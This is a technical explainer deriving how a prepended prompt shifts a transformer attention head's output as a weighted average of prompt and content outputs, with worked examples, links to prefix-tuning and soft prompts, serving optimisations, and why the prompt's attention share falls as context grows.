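# How a prepended prompt changes a transformer's attention output, and how much control that gives

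## Self-attention and the ways of adding a prompt

Given a text, a large language model computes a probability for each possible next word. These probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Prompting means steering the model by changing the text while leaving the weights unchanged. Most commonly, a user or developer puts an instruction before a question or document.

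*Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "Think step by step" as its example of a prepended prompt. With this instruction in front of a school maths problem, a model is more likely to write out its working before it answers than when it gets the problem alone. The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the added words change the computation on the words after them.

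In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that "Let's think step by step" raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another arithmetic set. They put the phrase after the question, as the opening words of the answer, and this position affects what it can influence inside the model. Their baseline used words such as "The answer is", which left the model little room to reason before answering.

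Gains of that size now depend a good deal on the baseline prompt. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) suggests that current models write out steps unasked because their training data contained so many worked solutions. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate of the 36 models in their study gained 2.7 points from step-by-step prompting when the baseline requested a direct answer, and 16.0 points when the baseline forced one. The visible effect of an instruction therefore depends on what the model would have done without it. The instruction's effect on the model's internal computation is a separate matter and can be described exactly.

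### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding, and combines it with information about the token's position in the sequence. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and in the original design it had 512 entries.

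Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block computes an update and adds it to the hidden state, so the hidden state at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the updates from all earlier blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which layers pass information to each other. (Transformers also rescale their hidden states around each block, which the equations below leave out.) After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token, appends one token to the text, and repeats, so each step also depends on the answer so far.

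The feed-forward block consists of two linear maps with a simple nonlinear function between them. It acts on each token's hidden state separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. If "Think step by step" alters the hidden state of a number in the maths problem, it must do so through an attention block.

### Attention for one token

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, eight per layer in the original transformer. Each head has three weight matrices, which turn the hidden state $x_i$ of token $i$ into three shorter vectors: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The queries and keys determine how much attention each token receives, and the values carry the information passed between tokens.

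To compute its output for token $i$, the head first works out a score for each token $j$ that $i$ may attend to:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key, 64 in the original design. The division keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so long vectors would otherwise tend to produce very large scores. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head returns the weighted sum of the values:

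$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the weights sum to 1, more attention to one token means less to the others.

The sums stop at $j = i$ because the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A model that generates text from left to right needs this mask because it must predict each token from the preceding ones alone. Software applies the mask by setting the scores of later tokens to $-\infty$, whose exponential is zero.

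With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices, one expression covers the whole sequence:

$$H = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

The matrix $M$ has 0 for permitted pairs and $-\infty$ for forbidden ones, the softmax acts on each row, and row $i$ of $H$ is the $h_i$ above. Implementations use the matrix form because it is fast, but the sum is more convenient for studying prompts because its terms can be separated into those from the prompt and those from everything else.

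Finally, an output projection $W_O$ maps the heads' results back to the width of the hidden state. Vaswani and colleagues describe this as concatenating the results and multiplying once by $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of $W_O$ and summing the products. A change in one head's output therefore enters the residual stream multiplied by a fixed matrix, regardless of the other heads' outputs.

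In the first layer, the maths problem's tokens have the same embeddings in both runs and so, apart from differences due to position, the same queries, keys, values and scores with one another. The prompted run adds one term for each instruction token to both the numerator and the denominator of the attention output. From the second layer on, the problem's hidden states also differ, and so do the queries, keys and values that each head computes from them. The instruction's hidden states are the same in every layer whatever problem follows, because the mask stops its tokens from attending to later ones. Kojima and colleagues' phrase comes after the question, so the question's hidden states are the same as they would be without it, and only the phrase itself and the answer's tokens can attend to the phrase.

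### Text prompts, soft prompts and prefixes

A written instruction puts extra keys and values in front of a text. Trained vectors can do this too, and research on prompts relies on them heavily, partly because they are easier to analyse than words.

A text prompt is a sequence of ordinary tokens, so the only choice is which tokens to use. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) replace the embeddings of the prompt's words with a soft prompt, a set of trained vectors that correspond to no word. If $X_e$ is the matrix of embeddings for the user's text and $P_e$ is the matrix of trained vectors, the model's input is $[P_e; X_e]$. Training adjusts $P_e$ to make the right answers more probable and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The soft prompt sets vectors only at the input layer. In later layers, the model computes the hidden states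 at the prompt positions as it would for any token.

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, add a prefix at every layer by supplying trained keys and values directly to each attention head. The model computes nothing at the prefix positions, and content tokens attend to these extra keys and values. Some later work defines the prefix slightly more narrowly. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, and *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) train a single vector $s$ for each position and compute its key and value with the head's frozen matrices, as $W_K s$ and $W_V s$. Every prefix of this kind is also a prefix in Li and Liang's sense, but a freely chosen key and value need not come from the same $s$.

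The three methods differ greatly in how much they let the user choose. The counts below are for five positions in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model with 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 entries.

| Method | Where it enters | What there is to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | Input layer | 5 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 |
| Soft prompt | Input layer | 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 numbers |
| Prefix | Every layer | 5 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 245,760 numbers |

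Any text prompt can be reproduced as a soft prompt by setting each trained vector to the embedding of the corresponding word. But not every soft prompt matches a text prompt, because a vocabulary has finitely many vectors and a soft prompt's vectors can lie anywhere between them. Petrov and colleagues found that this extra freedom produces more distinct outputs from LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta. Prompting it with each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary gave 24,426 distinct completions, while varying one trained vector gave at least 46,812 distinct ten-token sequences.

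A soft prompt can be turned into a prefix that has the same effect on the text after it. We run the frozen model on the soft prompt, record the keys and values that each head computes at the prompt positions, and use them as a prefix in place of the soft prompt. Because of the causal mask, these keys and values don't depend on the text that follows. In the first layer, each content token therefore attends to the same keys and values as before, so it enters the second layer with the same hidden state. The same reasoning applies to every later layer. Petrov and colleagues use this construction, setting the prefix at each deeper layer to what the model would have computed at those positions. The match is exact only if the content tokens keep their position numbers. For example, text that follows five soft-prompt vectors must still start at position six when the prefix replaces them.

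The construction fails without the causal mask. Lester and colleagues worked with the T5 model, whose encoder lets every token attend to every other, so the prompt's hidden states change with the input. In their words, the model can update these states "as contextualized by an input example". A fixed list of keys and values cannot in general reproduce that. The nesting is exact for models that apply the causal mask throughout, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA.

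A prefix can hold keys and values at layer 20 that no choice of input vectors would produce, and Li and Liang measured how much this freedom helps. They trained GPT-2 Medium to turn tables of restaurant data into sentences and scored the output by BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts. The prefix scored 69.7. Training the input vectors alone gave 48.1 with one position and 62.2 with ten, and using twenty brought no further gain. They also tried placing the trained keys and values between the table and the sentence, which gave 67.9 at best. They attribute this lower score to the mask, because trained vectors at the front can influence the hidden states of both the table and the output, but those in the middle can influence only the output's.

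More freedom does not always work better in practice. Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts caught up with retraining all the weights as models grew, and matched it at 11 billion weights on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. Ranking the three methods by freedom still matters for arguments about limits, because if no prefix can achieve a result, no soft prompt or written instruction can either, at least in a model with a causal mask. But a proof that some prefix can achieve a result doesn't show that any sequence of words can.

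### Notation, and the point in dispute

Prompt tokens are the tokens of the instruction, and content tokens are those of the text that follows, including the answer so far. (For a soft prompt or a prefix, the trained positions take the place of the prompt tokens.) Take one content token $i$ in one head of one layer. Write $P$ for the set of prompt tokens and $C$ for the content tokens up to and including $i$. Three quantities describe what the head does:

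$$h_c = \frac{\sum_{j \in C} \exp(s_{ij})\, v_j}{\sum_{j \in C} \exp(s_{ij})}, \qquad h_p = \frac{\sum_{j \in P} \exp(s_{ij})\, v_j}{\sum_{j \in P} \exp(s_{ij})}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_{j \in P} \exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{j \in P \cup C} \exp(s_{ij})}$$

The content output $h_c$ is what the head would return if the token could attend only to content, and the prompt output $h_p$ is what it would return if the token could attend only to the prompt. The mixing weight $\lambda$ is the share of the token's attention that falls on the prompt, and it varies across tokens, heads and layers. All three use the queries, keys and values of the run in which the prompt is present, so above the first layer $h_c$ is no longer what the head would have returned in a run without the prompt.

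The symbol $\lambda$ comes from *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021), which defined it for prefixes. Liu and colleagues put their weight $w$ on the content instead, so $w = 1 - \lambda$.

Everyone accepts that the head's output with the prompt in place is the weighted average $(1-\lambda)h_c + \lambda h_p$. The dispute is over how much control this gives, meaning how far a prompt can change the behaviour of a whole model.

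One view is that a prompt can only select among abilities the model already has. Petrov and colleagues support this view by arguing that a prefix cannot change how a head divides its attention among the content tokens, relative to one another. A second view is that depth lets a prompt do far more, because each layer's altered output changes the next layer's queries and keys, and a large model has dozens of layers. A third view treats the prompt as a shift of adjustable strength. The identity can also be written as $h_c + \lambda(h_p - h_c)$, the content output plus a displacement, and Liu and colleagues estimate a direction of this kind from the model's hidden states and add it back at a strength they choose. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) gives this view some support. It finds that a plain translation of the hidden states accounts for most of an instruction's effect,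 though the small remainder has a disproportionate influence on behaviour.

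## Deriving the weighted average step by step

Take one content token $i$ in one head of one layer. Its attention output is one sum divided by another, and both sums run over the prompt tokens $P$ and the content tokens $C$, so both split into two parts. Write $Z_P$ for the sum of $\exp(s_{ij})$ over the prompt tokens and $Z_C$ for the same sum over the content tokens. The head's output is then

$$h_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in C} \exp(s_{ij})\, v_j + \sum_{j \in P} \exp(s_{ij})\, v_j}{Z_C + Z_P}$$

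The content half of the numerator would be an attention output in its own right if its denominator were $Z_C$ alone, and the prompt half would be one if its denominator were $Z_P$. Multiplying and dividing each half by the sum it needs gives

$$h_i = \frac{Z_C}{Z_C + Z_P}\cdot\frac{\sum_{j \in C} \exp(s_{ij})\, v_j}{Z_C} \;+\; \frac{Z_P}{Z_C + Z_P}\cdot\frac{\sum_{j \in P} \exp(s_{ij})\, v_j}{Z_P}$$

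The right-hand factors are the content output $h_c$ and the prompt output $h_p$. The left-hand factors add up to 1, and the one in front of $h_p$ is the mixing weight. Hence

$$\lambda = \frac{Z_P}{Z_C + Z_P}, \qquad h_i = (1-\lambda)\,h_c + \lambda\,h_p$$

These steps are exact and not specific to prompts. The same algebra would split the sum between two paragraphs of the user's question. Exponentials are always positive, so $\lambda$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the output lies on the line segment between $h_c$ and $h_p$.

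### A worked example

Suppose token $i$ can attend to two prompt tokens and two content tokens, and values have only two entries.

| Token | Score | Exponential | Value | Weight in the full softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2 | 7.389 | (0, 2) | 0.6103 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 1.000 | (2, 0) | 0.0826 |
| Content 1 | 1 | 2.718 | (1, 0) | 0.2245 |
| Content 2 | 0 | 1.000 | (0, 1) | 0.0826 |

The prompt's exponentials add up to $Z_P = 8.389$ and the content's to $Z_C = 3.718$, so $\lambda = 8.389 / 12.107 \approx 0.69$. Within the content, the two tokens receive weights of 0.731 and 0.269, which gives $h_c = (0.731, 0.269)$. Within the prompt, the weights are 0.881 and 0.119, so $h_p = (0.238, 1.762)$. The weighted average is

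$$0.307 \times (0.731,\ 0.269) + 0.693 \times (0.238,\ 1.762) \approx (0.39,\ 1.30)$$

The direct calculation uses the last column of the table, without the grouping. The first entry of the output is $0.2245 \times 1 + 0.0826 \times 2 \approx 0.39$, and the second is $0.0826 \times 1 + 0.6103 \times 2 \approx 1.30$, so the two methods agree.

### The size of the shift

Subtracting $h_c$ from both sides of the identity isolates the shift:

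$$h_i - h_c = \lambda\,(h_p - h_c)$$

Let $V$ be the length of the longest value vector among all the tokens. An average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them, so neither $h_p$ nor $h_c$ is longer than $V$, and their difference is at most $2V$ long. This bounds the shift:

$$\lVert \lambda\,(h_p - h_c) \rVert \le 2\lambda V$$

In the worked example the shift is $(-0.34, 1.03)$, which has length 1.09. The longest value has length 2, so the bound is 2.77. The bound is loose here because a shift can reach it only if $h_p$ and $h_c$ point in opposite directions and both have length $V$.

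The bound is most restrictive when $\lambda$ is small. If a token gives 1% of its attention to the prompt, the shift in that head is at most 2% of the longest value's length. A large $\lambda$ allows a large shift but doesn't guarantee one, since the shift is zero if $h_p$ equals $h_c$, however much attention the prompt receives. If the prompt's values are all close to zero, the shift is roughly $-\lambda h_c$, so the prompt weakens the head's output without changing its direction.

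Each head's shift enters the residual stream through that head's block of $W_O$, and the results add up. With a superscript $r$ for the head, the total shift for token $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \sum_r W_O^{(r)}\, \lambda^{(r)} \left(h_p^{(r)} - h_c^{(r)}\right)$$

The length of $\Delta_i$ is at most the sum of $2\lambda^{(r)}V^{(r)}$ over the heads, with each term multiplied by the largest factor by which $W_O^{(r)}$ can stretch a vector. Small shifts in many heads can add up to a large one if they point the same way after the projection.

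The block as a whole generally has no single mixing weight. Suppose two heads have projected content outputs of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, projected prompt outputs of zero, and prompt weights of $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ respectively. Their combined output is $(0.1, 0.9)$, which is not on the line between the content-only output $(1, 1)$ and the prompt-only output $(0, 0)$. So a prompt can change the balance between heads, even though each head's output can only move along the line between its own content and prompt outputs.

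### Attention among the content tokens

The derivation also shows what happens to the attention that the content tokens receive. With the prompt in place, the weight on content token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{Z_C + Z_P} = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{Z_C}$$

The last fraction is the weight that $j$ would receive if the head ignored the prompt. Every content token's weight shrinks by the same factor, $1-\lambda$, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same:

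$$\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ik}} = \exp(s_{ij} - s_{ik})$$

In the worked example, the first content token gets 2.72 times as much attention as the second, both without the prompt (0.731 against 0.269) and with it (0.2245 against 0.0826).

Petrov and colleagues derive this result for a prefix with one position and describe the prefix as stealing attention from the content. In their example, if "tomato" attends more to "salad" than to any other word in a text, it will still do so with any prefix in front. Retraining the weights can change this relative attention, because new query and key matrices can change the difference $s_{ij} - s_{ik}$. They note that the comparison requires the layer's input to be the same with and without the prefix, as it is at the first attention layer. When they applied a trained prefix to the first layer of LLaMA, the relative attention over the content stayed the same.

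### From prefixes to written instructions

He and colleagues derived the weighted average for prefixes in order to compare them with adapters, which are small trainable networks inserted into a model whose own weights stay frozen. An adapter takes a vector $h$, maps it to a few dimensions, applies a simple nonlinear function $f$, maps the result back to full width and adds it to $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h + f(h W_{\text{down}})\,W_{\text{up}}$$

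For a prefix with keys $P_k$ and values $P_v$, they rewrite the head's output in nearly the same form. Here $x$ is the token's hidden state as it enters the layer, $h$ is the attention output over the content, and vectors are rows. They leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep the formula short.

$$h \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,h + \lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}(x W_q P_k^{\top})\,P_v$$

The matrix $W_q P_k^{\top}$ corresponds to the adapter's $W_{\text{down}}$, the softmax to $f$, and $P_v$ to $W_{\text{up}}$. The number of prefix positions corresponds to the adapter's bottleneck width, so a prefix with five positions can only add combinations of five fixed vectors in each head. Unlike an adapter, a prefix also scales down the existing output when it adds its own. It takes the layer's input $x$, while a standard adapter takes the layer's output $h$, and it acts separately in every head.

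The keys and values in the prefix term are independent of the content, but the term also depends on the query of token $i$, which is a content token. He et al. label the whole term as independent of the content, which is accurate only for the keys and values. Two tokens in the same text can have different prompt outputs, because their queries can produce different attention weights over the prefix positions. Above the first layer, a token's query also carries information from earlier content. The vector $h_p$ is the same for every token only when there is a single prefix position, because the softmax then gives that position all of the weight.

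*Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (Jiang, Mao et al., 2023) repeats the derivation for image classification models and extends it to soft prompts. Soft prompt positions have their own hidden states, so they attend to other positions as well as being attended to. The output at a prompt position is therefore also a weighted average, with a second weight $\beta$ equal to the share of its attention that goes to the content. Image models usually have no causal mask, so $\beta$ is greater than zero. The causal mask in a left-to-right language model makes $\beta$ zero, so $\lambda$ is the only weight needed.

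In 2025, Liu and colleagues restated the identity for written instructions such as "Think step by step". The algebra is the same as for a prefix, except that the prompt's keys and values come from word embeddings instead of training. Their $w$ is $1-\lambda$. They note that ordinary prompting doesn't let the user control the size of the shift, and designed their method to provide that control.

### The mixture-of-experts reading

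*Mixture of Experts Meets Prompt-Based Continual Learning* (2024) describes the same formula as a mixture of experts, a model that averages the outputs of several components, called experts, using weights that a gate computes from the input. In an attention head, each token $j$ supplies one expert, whose output is the value $v_j$, and the softmax over the scores is the gate. All the tokens in a layer share one set of experts, but each token has its own gate.

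On this reading, a prefix adds experts that share a softmax with the existing ones. The mixing weight $\lambda$ is the total weight that the gate gives to the added experts. One can also split the gate into two stages. The first divides the weight between prompt and content, and the second divides each share among individual tokens. Multiplying the two stages gives the ordinary attention weights.

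This reading lets researchers treat training a prefix as a statistical estimation problem. *Mixture of Experts Meets Prompt-Based Continual Learning* shows that the error in the estimated prefix can shrink as slowly as $1/\log^{\tau}(n)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\tau$ is a positive constant. With $\tau = 1$, halving the error would require squaring the number of examples, for instance from a thousand to a million. As a remedy, the paper adds a nonlinear term to the scores of the prefix positions.

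*Revisiting Prefix-Tuning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same framework to explain a practical trick. Li and Liang had found that training was unstable when they adjusted a prefix's keys and values directly, so they used a small network to generate both from a smaller matrix. Le and colleagues prove that tying each key to its value in this way makes the estimates converge faster. Work on image models has continued this approach. For example, *One-Prompt Strikes Back* (2025) shares a single prompt across many tasks.

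The mixture-of-experts reading describes a single head exactly, but the word "expert" can mislead here. In mixture-of-experts language models, each expert is a feed-forward network that computes something from its input. A prefix expert returns the same vector whatever the text, and only its gate responds to the input. This is also true of the tokens in a written instruction, because the causal mask prevents the text that follows from changing their values. Describing a prompt as a set of new experts is therefore no evidence that it gives the model new abilities.

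### What λ and h_c refer to

The notation in these papers makes it easy to think of $\lambda$ as one number that measures how strongly a prompt acts. Liu and colleagues call their $w$ "a scalar" and place it in front of a matrix that holds the outputs of all the query's tokens. But each token has its own query and so its own scores, and each needs its own weight. With the outputs of all content tokens stacked as rows, the correct form for one head is

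$$H = (I - \Lambda)\,H_c + \Lambda\,H_p$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix with one $\lambda$ for each token. He and colleagues write $\lambda(x)$, which makes the dependence on the token visible.

The weight also differs between heads and layers. If a second head in the worked example gave both prompt tokens a score of 0 and the content tokens scores of 2 and 1, the same token's $\lambda$ would be 0.17 in that head instead of 0.69. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so one prompt produces 384 mixing weights for every content token, and 38,400 for a text of 100 tokens. A single figure for a prompt's attention mass is always an average over many of these weights.

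He et al. describe $h_c$ as the original attention without prefixes, which is accurate only for the first layer. In later layers, $h_c$ differs from the head's output in a run without the prompt. They note in a footnote that changing one hidden state indirectly affects all the later ones.

Write $h_i^{0}$ for the head's output in a separate run without the prompt. The full effect of the prompt on the head then has two parts:

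$$h_i - h_i^{0} = (h_c - h_i^{0}) + \lambda\,(h_p - h_c)$$

The second part is the shift that arises in this layer. The first part comes from changes in earlier layers, so it is zero in the first layer. Suppose a second-layer head's content scores would be 1 and 0 without the prompt, but the first layer's shift changes token $i$'s query so that they become 0 and 1. With the values from the worked example, $h_c$ becomes $(0.27, 0.73)$ instead of $(0.73, 0.27)$. The prompt has reversed which content token gets more attention, and would have done so even if $\lambda$ in this head were close to zero.

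This is consistent with the result about ratios. In any layer, a head's attention to the prompt does not change the ratios among the content tokens' attention weights, which depend only on the current scores. But above the first layer, those scores can differ from the scores in the unprompted run, because the prompt can change the layer's inputs. The view that depth lets a prompt do far more depends mainly on how large this inherited change becomes in a deep model.

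### Positions and the start token

Even in the first layer, $h_c$ matches the unprompted output only if adding a prompt does not change the content's scores and values. Whether it does depends on how the model represents positions, because a prompt shifts the content to later positions. For example, a five-token instruction moves the first word of the user's text from position 1 to position 6.

GPT-2 uses absolute positions, adding a trained vector for each position to the token's embedding. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* splits the exponential of each first-layer attention score into two factors, one that depends only on the attended token's position and one that depends on which token it is. Moving the text changes the position factors. The ratio of attention between two content tokens stays the same only if their position factors change in the same proportion,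 which the design does not guarantee. The position vectors also enter the values, so $h_c$ can change even when the ratios do not.

LLaMA uses a relative scheme called rotary encoding. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so their dot product depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Written with a rotation matrix $R$,

$$(R_i\, q_i)\cdot(R_j\, k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k_j)$$

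A prompt shifts all content tokens by the same number of positions, so every distance $j-i$ within the content stays the same. Rotary position embeddings also don't rotate values. In the first layer of a model that uses them, $h_c$ therefore equals the head's output on the content alone. For GPT-2, numbering the unprompted text's positions from 6 instead of 1 gives an equally clean comparison.

The special start token that many models place first also complicates the split into prompt and content, because it belongs to neither group. In a prompted run, the order is start token, prompt, content. If the start token counts as part of the prompt, $h_c$ leaves out a token that is present in the unprompted run. If it counts as content, the prompt separates it from the rest of the content, so rotary encoding no longer keeps all the distances fixed. Suppose the added distance lowers the start token's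 score from 3 to 2.5 while another content token's score stays at 1. The start token then gets 4.5 times that token's attention, down from 7.4 times.

This would hardly matter if the start token drew little attention, but models often give the first few tokens a great deal. *FocuSFT* (2026) found that after standard fine-tuning, only 13.5% of a model's attention went to the actual content of its context. A cleaner solution is to give the start token a group of its own. With $Z_S$ for the exponential of its score and $v_S$ for its value, the same algebra gives

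$$h_i = \frac{Z_S\, v_S + Z_P\, h_p + Z_C\, h_c}{Z_S + Z_P + Z_C}$$

The start token can attend only to itself and stays at position 1, so its key and value are the same in both runs at every layer. Only the query compared with that key, and the distance between their positions, can change.

### Attention without a softmax

The weighted average comes from dividing by $Z_C + Z_P$, which makes the prompt and content share a fixed total of attention. Some newer designs omit this division. *HLA* (2026) explains that linear attention removes the softmax so that a model can compress everything it has read into a fixed-size matrix. In the simplest version, the prompt and the content each add to this matrix, so the head's output is the sum of their contributions, and the prompt does not reduce the content's contribution. Versions that still divide by the total of their (positive) weights keep the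 weighted average, but their $\lambda$ is a ratio of functions of the queries and keys other than exponentials.

Many recent models are hybrids. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) describes a hybrid in which some layers use softmax attention and the rest are recurrent, meaning they update a running state one token at a time. The identity holds only in the softmax layers of such models. In a recurrent layer, the prompt acts through the state it leaves for the first content token.

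### The same identity in inference software

Engineers use this identity to serve language models to many users at once more quickly. A chatbot typically puts the same system prompt, a long block of instructions from the developer, in front of every conversation. The causal mask makes the prompt's keys and values identical in all of them, so the software can compute these once and store them. But *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out that ordinary attention code still reads the stored vectors from memory separately for each conversation at every step. For a long prompt, this reading takes up much of the time.

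*Hydragen* (Juravsky, Brown and colleagues, 2024) avoids the repetition by computing $h_p$ for all conversations together and $h_c$ for each one separately, then combining them. With large batches, it generated text from CodeLlama-13b, a model for writing code, up to 32 times as fast as vLLM, a widely used serving program. Lengthening the shared prompt from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens reduced Hydragen's speed by less than 15% and vLLM's by more than 90%. *RelayAttention for Efficient Large Language Model Serving with Long System Prompts* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built the same split into vLLM and doubled its throughput on a chatbot workload with Llama2-7B. It numbers the positions of each user's text continuing from the end of the system prompt, because the position encoding would otherwise be wrong.

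The method predates its use for prompts. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) traces it to a 2018 technique for computing a softmax piece by piece, which FlashAttention, a standard attention program, later adopted. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) state it in general form in *FlashInfer*. For any group of tokens, they store the attention output within the group and the logarithm of its sum of exponentials, and they define an operation that merges two such pairs into one. The order of merging doesn't affect the result, so a program can split a text into any number of pieces and process them on separate machines. Several leading serving programs, including vLLM and SGLang, have adopted FlashInfer's code.

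These programs return the same result as ordinary attention. *JevSpawn* (2026) proves this layer by layer, assuming that both calculations use the same positions, mask, weights and starting states, and that the arithmetic is exact. Real hardware rounds numbers, so the results can differ in the last digits.

The programs store logarithms because the sums themselves can become too large. The exponential of a score of 89 already exceeds the largest number that the common 32-bit format can hold. With $L_P = \log Z_P$ and $L_C = \log Z_C$, the mixing weight becomes

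$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(L_C - L_P)}$$

Zhu and colleagues' code computes the weight on the system prompt this way for every token, head and layer. In the worked example, $L_P$ is 2.13 and $L_C$ is 1.31, and the formula again gives 0.69. $\lambda$ depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged.

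## What sets the weight on the prompt, and why it falls as the text grows

Each of the two logarithms, $L_P$ and $L_C$, grows when its group has more tokens or when those tokens score higher. Separating these two effects shows why the prompt tends to lose weight as the text gets longer.

Suppose there are $m$ prompt tokens and $n$ content tokens. Then $Z_P$ is $m$ times the average exponentiated score in the prompt, and $Z_C$ is $n$ times the average in the content. Let $\delta$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages:

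$$\delta = \ln \frac{Z_P/m}{Z_C/n}$$

The difference $L_P - L_C$ equals $\ln(m/n) + \delta$, so the mixing weight becomes

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\left[\ln\frac{m}{n}+\delta\right]\right)}$$

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1 and gives one half at zero. The term $\ln(m/n)$ depends only on the two lengths. $\delta$ is the prompt's advantage per token, and it differs across tokens, heads and layers because the scores do. In the worked example of the previous section, both groups had two tokens, so the length term was zero and the weight of 0.69 came from $\delta = 0.81$ alone.

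### A 50-token instruction in a growing text

If a 50-token instruction precedes 950 tokens of content and $\delta = 0$, prompt tokens and content tokens receive the same attention on average, so $\lambda$ is 50/1,000, or 5%. For the prompt to receive half of the attention, its exponentiated scores must average 19 times the content's, so $\delta$ must be $\ln 19$, or about 2.9. If $\delta$ keeps that value while the content grows to 99,950 tokens, $\lambda$ falls to about 0.9%.

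| Content tokens | $\lambda$ if $\delta = 0$ | $\lambda$ if $\delta = 2.94$ | $\delta$ needed for $\lambda = 50\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 95% | 0 |
| 950 | 5% | 50% | 2.94 |
| 9,950 | 0.5% | 8.7% | 5.29 |
| 99,950 | 0.05% | 0.9% | 7.60 |

Heads that attend strongly to the prompt lose little of that attention at first as the text grows. At a fixed $\delta$, a tenfold increase in content lowers the weight on the prompt from 99% to 91% in one head, but from 1% to 0.1% in another.

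A single prompt token can supply the whole advantage, because $\delta$ compares averages of exponentials and the largest scores dominate these averages. If all 950 content tokens and 49 of the 50 prompt tokens score 0, a score of 6.8 on the remaining prompt token brings $\lambda$ to 50%.

Longer content does not always reduce the prompt's weight much. A new token with a very low score adds one to $n$ but almost nothing to $Z_C$, so $\delta$ rises by about as much as $\ln(m/n)$ falls. The drop from 50% to 0.9% assumes that the 99,000 added tokens score as high, on average, as the first 950.

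But $\delta$ cannot rise forever. Most current models rescale each hidden state to a fixed length before computing queries and keys, which keeps every score between $-B$ and $B$ for some number $B$ that depends on the weights. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, uses this to prove that

$$\lambda \le \frac{m\,e^{2B}}{m+n}$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as $n$ grows, so in such a model every head's weight on a fixed prompt must too. But the bound barely limits that weight in texts of ordinary length. It still holds if we replace $2B$ with the gap between a query's highest and lowest scores, which Xiang measured in Pythia-160m, a small open model. The median gap was about 2 before training and 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3 after it. With a gap of 17, the bound for a 50-token prompt stays above 100% until the content reaches about 1.2 billion tokens.

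Measured attention to the prompt falls much sooner than the bound requires. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, Xiang found that it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the text, out to 2,048 tokens. The prompt's share of attention multiplied by the total number of tokens stayed between 6 and 11 from the 64th token on. If $\delta$ were 0, this product would equal the prompt's length, roughly 30 tokens, so $\delta$ was negative in this layer. In the second layer, the product rose from 12 to 17 as the text grew from 128 to 2,048 tokens. For a 30-token prompt, this means $\delta$ rose by about 0.5 while the length term fell by about 2.8.

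### Several sources in one context

A chatbot's context usually holds a system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own earlier answers. The split into two groups extends to any number of them. For a group $g$ with $n_g$ tokens, let $Z_g$ be its sum of exponentials, $h_g$ the attention output within the group, and $\mu_g$ the logarithm of its average exponentiated score. Then

$$h_i = \sum_g \lambda_g\, h_g, \qquad \lambda_g = \frac{Z_g}{\sum_k Z_k} = \frac{n_g\,e^{\mu_g}}{\sum_k n_k\,e^{\mu_k}}, \qquad \sum_g \lambda_g = 1$$

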